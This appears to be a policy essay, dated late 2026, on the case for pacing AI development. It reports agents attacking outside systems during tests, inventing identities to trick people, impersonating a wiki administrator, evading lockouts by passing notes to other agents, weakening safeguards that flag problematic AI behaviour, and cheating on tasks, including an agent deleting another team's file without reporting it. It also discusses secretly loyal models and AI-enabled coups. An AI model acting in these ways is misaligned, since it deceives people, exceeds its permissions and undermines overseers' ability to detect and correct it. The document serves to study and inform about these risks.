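Anthropic's Claude models also attacked outside systems during the company's security tests, three times according to *Anthropic has some alignment problems* and four according to Mascellino. In August, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Agents in those tests invented human identities to try to trick people, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026). Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning and planned to have METR review its incidents.

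Moody also describes an earlier case in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. In May, one of them created an account whose name looked identical to the administrator's. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

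The best-known cases come from security tests, in which developers ask a model to hack something and often turn its safeguards down. User reports give some idea of what goes wrong in ordinary work. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* describes Reward Hacking in the Wild, a website that has collected 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. About 79% involved negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% involved severe harm, such as an irreversible loss. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI model sorted them. They also can't be used to work out how often agents misbehave, because people don't post about the runs that went well.

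### How often models cheat

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published data on how often AI agents cheat. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, it gave 20 models ordinary tasks and recorded the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

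| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with published weights | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be chance. The cheating rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating from one model to the next. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

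Even a 0.8% cheating rate matters when a company runs thousands of agents. It means about ten cheats among 1,200 agents, and the number may grow if agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. On a new problem with no earlier work to copy, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A third of Vaid's agents cheated in the first round with nobody to imitate, so his set-up was far more tempting than Gray Swan's and the percentages don't transfer directly. But the pattern matches what happened on OpenAI's message board, where agents cited their peers'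 behaviour as a reason to join in.

AISI's results are less encouraging than the best results in Gray Swan's table. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five frontier models AISI tested on hacking tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) described tests in which another AI model simulated the whole scenario, so no real system was at risk. With the filters that normally block such activity switched off, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Two months later, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's table. These results don't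 show whether OpenAI fixed the problem in between or whether a model can behave well on office tasks and badly in a hacking test.

An Anthropic experiment from August suggests that minor cheating can lead to worse behaviour. Models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Anthropic had deliberately trained a version of Claude to seek reward, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal development.

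### Evidence that developers can fix faults

Another Anthropic study from August supports the developers' hope that AI can do much of the safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

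The result applies only to "well-characterized" faults, where the agents had a measurement to improve, as models do in coding and mathematics. OpenAI built its test for attacks on infrastructure only after the attack on Hugging Face, so automated researchers would have had no such score to improve before the attack. Success on small models also may not carry over to frontier ones. Still, this is good evidence that AI can help to correct a fault quickly once someone has noticed and measured it.

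Progress in reading models' internal activity has been more mixed. Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete explanation of how a model works had proved difficult, and that the team would now concentrate on safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. The team has had more success turning internal activity into readable text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on this technique on its deployed models. But the team does not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence. They can give Anthropic a reason to investigate a model, but if they find no problem, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

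### From these cases to catastrophe

None of these incidents came close to threatening humanity. To pose an existential risk, the agents would have to keep their access after people tried to remove it. In July, Hugging Face locked them out, and most of the agents leading the attack had stopped a day earlier, probably because some outside process ended their runs. The agents would also need goals that extended beyond a test, and they would have to hide from people as persistently as they tried to fool the scorer. They would need far greater abilities too, enough to defeat defenders who were expecting them.

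The evidence on self-preservation is mixed. Some agents volunteered to end their own runs, which is evidence against it. But the group's project continued after individual agents' runs ended. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, and agents built a new board after OpenAI wiped the old one. This makes MIRI's claim that a system can resist interference without a survival instinct look more plausible, although these agents were resisting obstacles to a test score, not an attempt to shut them down.

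Sceptics can reasonably read the incidents as security failures that show a need for competent engineering and reveal little about superintelligence. OpenAI ran hacking software with reduced protections, gave it problems that had no solution, connected it to a server with internet access and missed repeated warnings. Moody objects to calling agents "rogue" because the word describes programs as if they were people and obscures the important issues. Most of OpenAI's remedies, such as isolated networks and clear rules on who can stop a run, are what a security team would recommend after a break-in by human hackers.

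Weak security explains how the agents got out better than it explains why they tried. Ordinary software doesn't search for a way around weak protections, but these agents did, against their instructions. OpenAI thinks its training may have contributed, because one of the runs behind the research model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. Blaming bad security isn't very reassuring either, since loss of control could easily begin with lapses like these. Nearly eight weeks passed between the agents' first access to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to the break-in, and a much more capable model could do a great deal in that time.

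The incidents are stronger evidence that AI is being developed too fast to be safe than that it can't be developed safely at all. OpenAI was able to identify causes and remedies within weeks, but it had to interrupt training to do so, at what it called significant cost and delay to its research. Nothing requires its competitors to accept the same delay. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, argues in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that developers will not get out of this "trap" without common rules, enforced uniformly and fairly.

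## AI systems that speed up AI research

Repairs like OpenAI's take time, and the need for that time is a separate premise of the case for slowing AI, whatever goals the models turn out to have. Researchers need time to notice a fault, understand it and test a remedy, legislators need time to write a law, and voters need time to decide what they think. If stronger models arrive sooner but this work takes as long as before, people are less prepared for each new model.

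Suppose researchers need eight months to learn how to supervise each new generation of models. If a generation arrives every twelve months, they finish with four months to spare. If one arrives every six months, they start work on the second generation two months late, the third four months late and the fourth six months late.

AI could also speed up safety work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives this as one reason to build an automated researcher, but adds that the company "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Automated researchers have done well on faults for which a measurement already exists, which are the easier ones, and AI does not speed up political processes such as elections. Human supervision is already limited. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 agent transcripts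 a week for closer review and sends roughly the 50 most urgent to a person.

Amodei gives this acceleration as his first reason for pacing. In September he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm more capable than the one in July, but no worse aligned, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. About a week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked companies to slow down voluntarily and also wanted mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

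### From writing code to choosing experiments

People use "recursive self-improvement" in very different senses, as two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* complain in a note published by METR (2026). This ambiguity would be a problem for Representative Greg Casar's proposal to ban recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, which Anthropic says does not exist yet. But AI can start to speed up AI research long before such a system exists, while people still do part of the work.

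Take a researcher who suspects that a change to the training method would let a model learn more from the same text. AI can take over the work in stages:

1. An agent writes the code for the change, so the researcher has it in hours instead of days.
2. The agent starts a small training run to try the change, watches for faults and restarts the run if it crashes.
3. The agent analyses the results and works out whether the improvement is real or a fluke.
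4. The agent decides what to try next, and the researcher only approves its plans or sets a general direction.
5. The developers put the changes that worked into their next large training run. The resulting model is better at the first four stages, and the cycle begins again.

Until AI can handle the fourth stage, the work has to wait for people to read results and have ideas. OpenAI had not reached that stage by August 2026. It sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's scheme, which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The agents did more in every category than in January, with notable gains in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output. They worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Several teams saw attendance fall at their help sessions for researchers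 with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI calls what it has now an automated research intern and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

Besides speeding up research, an agent that works on the next model could pass on its own faults or weaken the checks that would reveal them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an October incident in which two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Partly because they fear sabotage, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies be allowed to use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months before.

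### A model of the feedback loop

Whether the loop speeds up or loses force depends on a contest between two effects. Better AI does more research, but research gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries. Economists describe this with a standard growth equation:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · S^λ

The growth rate of AI capability is c · S^λ / A^β, where *A* is the capability of AI, *S* is the amount of research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the speed, because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly past progress makes new discoveries harder, which lowers the growth rate.

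As long as people do the research, *S* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does the research, *S* becomes proportional to *A*, because a more capable AI system provides more research effort. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so each advance makes the next one come faster if λ is larger than β and slower if λ is smaller.

Each doubling of capability takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the series runs as follows:

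| λ − β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | All later doublings included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | About 41 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | No limit |
| −0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | No limit |

The 41 months in the first row are the sum of an infinite series: 12 / (1 − 0.707) ≈ 41. Taken literally, this means that AI would become infinitely capable in under three and a half years. That result depends on the equation's assumptions that *c*, λ and β never change and that research effort can always keep up with capability. These assumptions would fail well before the twentieth doubling, which would take about 12 hours, far less time than a large training run takes. The model is more useful for judging whether the next two or three doublings will be shorter or longer than the last.

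The loop can cause a dangerous burst of speed even if λ does not exceed β. When a company goes from a few thousand human researchers to a vast number of AI copies, *S* jumps all at once. If λ is 0.5, a hundredfold jump makes progress ten times faster at first, even if each later doubling takes longer than the one before.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best outside measurement of whether progress has sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

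The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got only 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic tunes its models less to such tests than its competitors do. Overall, METR estimates a speed-up of about two times on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

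Public models don't show all of this acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at those models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that much harder to believe. Even informed observers had expected less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had predicted a speed-up this year by a factor of between 1.15 and 1.3.

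METR also estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a tentative answer of about 80%, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The METR researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Showing that λ exceeds β would take several more doublings in the rate of progress, each taking less time than the last, without a matching rise in chips or staff. One doubling is not enough, because a single jump in research effort would have the same effect.

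Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and found it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, also of METR, thought in November that Anthropic had crossed it.

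On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The policy covers observed or expected acceleration, and Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR and Anthropic therefore still disagree about whether the July models had already met the threshold, and the public cannot check because of Anthropic's redactions.

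### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee it, and how companies divide their computing power. By Anthropic's first estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" roughly means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

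According to IT之家, Anthropic got these figures by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorting them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of automation. Anthropic sells Claude, so it was using its own product to judge how much that product contributes. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. That is a long way to extrapolate from half a year of data, especially if the remaining tasks are the hardest to automate.

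OpenAI reports that in October its agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise may not be due to better models alone.

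OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1 / 0.6). This estimate is based only on survey answers about a hypothetical trade, but the gain is much smaller than counts of agent-hours or lines of code would suggest.

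### The bottleneck objection

Sceptics argue that speeding up one part of research soon leaves another part as the bottleneck. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If coding takes half the time on a project and AI makes it 23 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.9 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code.

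At that time, Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code as in 2024. A second note from METR (2026) explains that we can infer so little about research from this figure because two very different situations could produce it. AI might have made coding at least 23 times faster, with extra code worth so little that researchers moved their time to other work. Or it might have made coding only somewhat faster, with extra code so valuable that researchers wrote far more of it.

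Estimates also differ on how much faster people would have to work to double the overall rate of progress. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that it would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the fourfold gain it was seeing. Redwood Research disagreed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that it would be enough for researchers to work about five times faster. METR's later finding is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's estimate unless productivity rose enormously within a few months or something other than AI accounts for most of what METR found.

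### Computing power, experiment time and judgment

Ideas about AI need testing, and the tests use the same scarce chips as everything else. A hundred times as many researchers would not be much help if they all had to queue for the same computers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which indicates how easily one input can replace another. If computing power *K* and research labour *L* are equally important, research effort is

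S = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

If AI multiplies the labour by 100 while the number of chips stays the same, effort rises about 30-fold when σ is 2 but does not quite double when σ is 0.5. In the second case, adding more researchers could never raise effort past double its original level, so *S* would stop growing in proportion to *A* and the loop would stall until the company got more chips.

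Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline version, labour replaces computing power easily. In a second version, which accounts for frontier experiments needing ever larger models, labour can hardly replace computing power at all. The same data therefore support either a self-accelerating loop of AI research or a loop that stalls, depending on whether experiments have to be run at frontier scale.

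The time some experiments take also limits the speed of AI research, as does the supply of chips. If a training run lasts three months, even a very capable AI system cannot get the final result in the first week. Developers can test ideas on small models first, but some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. Large runs would then set the pace of research, although good judgment about which ones to try would save a lot of time.

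METR's and Epoch AI's tests of open-ended work indicated that current models lack that judgment more than anything else. OpenAI's agents still needed human help in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully between February and August. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, thinks forecasters overlook how much messier real research is than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that forecasters extrapolate from test scores. The extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing.

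METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR had better access than any of the sceptics, so its finding deserves considerable weight. However, the finding concerns one company and mostly tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

### Does λ exceed β?

Nobody can observe either exponent directly, but researchers can estimate their ratio from the past. If capability has grown at a steady rate, then S^λ and A^β must have grown equally fast, because otherwise the growth rate would have changed. It follows that

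λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of S).

For example, if software efficiency doubles every year and research effort doubles every two years, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of effort. At that ratio of 2, the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research would accelerate.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses this method. It measures effort by the growth in the number of human researchers and draws on the rate of progress in several areas of computing. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so the ratio is probably above 1 and the loop could sustain itself without any more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second source of feedback, in which a richer economy pays for more research. In its simulation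 of an economy that fully automated software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as task automation advanced fast enough.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He calculates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, because each step of progress has taken far more money, people and chips than the last. His essay, published in September, also argued that there was no sign of acceleration, but METR's assessment has since undermined that claim. His estimate of the loop's strength could still be right, since the speed-up at Anthropic might be a one-off. Naam accepts that he could be wrong and wants better data.

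A serious weakness of Forethought's method is that it may credit researchers with some progress that came from chips, because companies bought far more computing power over the same years in which they hired more researchers. That would make the ratio too high. Naam's calculation counts the extra resources but relies on figures from a period when AI did very little of the research, and AI's share is now changing month by month. The published estimates therefore fall on both sides of the threshold. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that an "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out, and that the public evidence consists almost entirely of what companies choose to release.

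Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's September essay, is agnostic about the explosion. He is also unsure how much the question matters in practice, because he expects AI to surpass people at most or all things soon even without one. The argument about time does not depend on an explosion either. Researchers who need eight months per generation fall behind once the interval between generations drops from twelve months to six, roughly the change in pace METR estimates for Anthropic.

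## Dangers from AI systems that obey their owners

Even if safety researchers kept up and every AI system reliably did what its developers and users intended, some of those people would intend harm. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the leading companies do, but anyone who has the model's weights can remove the refusals with a little further training. That includes a thief, anyone who downloads a model with published weights, and the company's own managers, who could order their staff to do it.

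Critics therefore argue that governments would need to restrain AI development even if researchers solved alignment. Software makers need time to repair old flaws, AI companies to secure their model weights, and legislators to decide who may command AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials. However, a slowdown isn't always the right remedy for misuse, and could make some of these dangers worse by leaving fewer people in control of the technology.

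### Cyberattacks

Criminals and state-sponsored hackers already use AI agents. Many of these attackers use Artex, a framework that has an AI model search a network for weaknesses. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes largely automated campaigns since at least October against governments, police forces and other critical services. The agents combine several small configuration mistakes until they control the system, using any passwords they find along the way, so they rarely need a single major flaw.

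Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the tools gave typical attackers nothing they could not already get. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people, so in minutes they could find a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

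A week later the centre's tone had changed. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models had changed the risk for every organisation. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest test network, which had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no account, and had to take control of the research division's computers. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

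| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in in July, so even a model that failed this test could do real damage.

The test was easier than a real attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team responded, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models skip a stage. A well-guarded bank would be harder to break into. But at $168 per attack, a criminal could afford to target thousands of organisations and would need only a few attacks to succeed.

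The NCSC's two statements are compatible. In November it described real attackers, who relied largely on cheap open models and illegally resold access. AISI measured what the best models can do without filters. Attackers would have those capabilities if someone stole or published one of these models.

Defenders gain from AI too. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says AI helps people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. If developers remove old flaws faster than they add new ones, software could eventually become much safer than it was before AI.

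The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes the target, whereas a hospital can't let one experiment on the systems that keep patients alive. Futurescot reports that the NCSC hopes "blue" agents will eventually contain attacks at machine speed while "red" agents look for weaknesses. This supports a modest slowdown better than a long halt, because defenders need the stronger models too.

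Criminal law deters only people who fear arrest. Opponents of new AI rules can fairly say that ordinary law already covers hacking, which is a crime almost everywhere, but the FBI announced no arrests and named nobody responsible when it issued its December warning about AI cyberattacks on the U.S. government (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

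### Biological attacks

A biological attack could kill far more people, but the evidence that AI makes one easier is weaker. In a 2025 trial by the research group Active Site, AI models did not make novices noticeably better at laboratory work related to producing a virus. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice. This partly explains the result, which many people had taken as evidence that tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from experience, is a strong barrier. Models from 2026 gave much more accurate advice, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to current models, though this doesn't prove a novice could now succeed.

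The biosecurity organisation SecureBio also doubts that inexperience offers much protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. On the other side, Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, stresses that scores on biosecurity tests are far from an estimate of real danger. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider existing precautions sufficient.

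Those precautions include the models' own refusals and checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA. They work best against a lone attacker, who needs outside information and materials. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains that a government programme has its own scientists and suppliers, so other countries mostly have to deter it. The point about defenders is also weaker here, because a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, while a software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days.

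### Theft of model weights

Safeguards on a company's servers are useless against someone with a private copy of the model. Foreign intelligence services have the strongest motive to steal one, though criminals or a dishonest employee might also try. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

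Companies can encrypt the weights, limit who may read them and restrict how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. At one megabit per second, the same theft would take about three months, which gives security staff a good chance of noticing. But a speed limit doesn't stop someone who gets round it or carries a drive out of the building. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, identified 38 distinct ways to attack a company's weights. OpenAI's July incident isn't reassuring either, since its own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

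Stealing trade secrets is illegal, but the threat of prosecution does little to deter a foreign state. A state would gain much more from stealing a model than a criminal gang would, because running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre. Theft also undermines pacing, because a company can't spend its lead on safety work if a rival has already copied the model.

### Seizing power without soldiers or officials

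Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to collect taxes, and workers to keep the electricity on. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation in a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone. He might do it one department at a time and defend each step as a way to save money, so that nobody would have to agree to a coup.

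The leaders of an AI company could secretly train a model to behave normally but increase their power whenever it had the chance. If the company then used that model to build its successors, the model could pass on this secret loyalty, and governments and armies might buy the new models without knowing about it. Ordinary tests would probably miss the loyalty, because the model would behave well in them. A small group could also keep the strongest models to itself and use them to plan, hack and develop weapons while everyone else had weaker ones.

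Better alignment makes AI easier for its owners to misuse, since a machine that reliably does what it is told won't refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Developers could instead train models to refuse illegal orders from anyone, including their owners, but only if the owners wanted that or the law required it.

For now, the main protection against people using obedient AI to seize power is that the AI isn't capable enough. No army can replace its infantry with AI, and the best models still fall short at ordinary office work. Competing companies and branches of government would also resist a takeover, at least while none of them was far ahead. Laws against coups work only while the people or machines that enforce them will act against whoever gives them orders. Institutional safeguards, such as putting military AI under the control of several authorities, would need to be in place before AI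 replaced the people who can now refuse orders.

### When nobody needs citizens' work

People could also lose their power without anyone trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental progress in AI could erode human influence to the point of existential catastrophe, even without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. Companies and governments would replace people with cheaper, better systems, and each decision would look reasonable on its own.

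The argument is that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Employers need workers, who can strike or leave, and governments need taxes. Rich democracies raise roughly half of their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social contributions, which come mostly from pay. If AI did most of the work, that money would come from the owners of data centres instead, and governments would have more reason to please them than to please voters. Countries funded by oil are a partial precedent, because rulers who don't depend on taxpayers often give them little say. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an extreme outcome, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford basic necessities.

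Voting rights and strong institutions can outlast the need for people's labour. Most pensioners don't work, yet they have great influence in many democracies because they vote. Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a healthy democracy, but it built its institutions before it found the oil, and its government still depends on its citizens' work in many ways.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The objection is reasonable, since workers who saw their influence disappearing would presumably use what remained to demand a share of the profits or a slower pace. Whether they would act early enough is uncertain and depends largely on how quickly AI replaces them. Ordinary criminal law offers less protection against this danger than against any other from obedient AI,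 because people can lose power without anyone committing a crime.

### Attacking a rival before it gets ahead

Governments may fear another country's obedient AI so much that they act first. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will use a lead in AI to dominate it, at a loss of *D*. If stopping the rival now would mean a loss of *C*, acting looks better than waiting whenever *C* is less than *p* × *D*. If *D* is 100 and the loss from a war is 80, the state would attack only if *p* were above 80%. The loss from covertly sabotaging a data centre might be only 5, so the state would do that if *p* were above 5%.

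This makes sabotage much more likely than open war, though sabotage can provoke retaliation, which adds to the harm. The rival could promise not to abuse its lead, but the promise would be hard to believe because nothing would force the rival to keep it once it was far ahead. A state that wrongly believes its rival is close to superintelligence has the same reason to strike as one that is right.

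Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, since no state would rush for dominance if it expected others to disable its project. Nuclear deterrence works similarly, but a missile launch is much easier to recognise than a better algorithm. States would need to agree on what counts as a dangerous project and detect one early, and at present they can do neither reliably.

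### Where openness and secrecy conflict

The obvious protection against a small group with powerful AI is to give everyone else powerful AI too. Unfortunately, measures that spread power often help attackers, and measures against theft often concentrate power:

| Measure | What it helps prevent | What it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | Monopoly by one company or state | Misuse that nobody can monitor or reverse |
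| Offering the strongest models only to approved users | Cyber and biological attacks | A large advantage for whoever gets approval |
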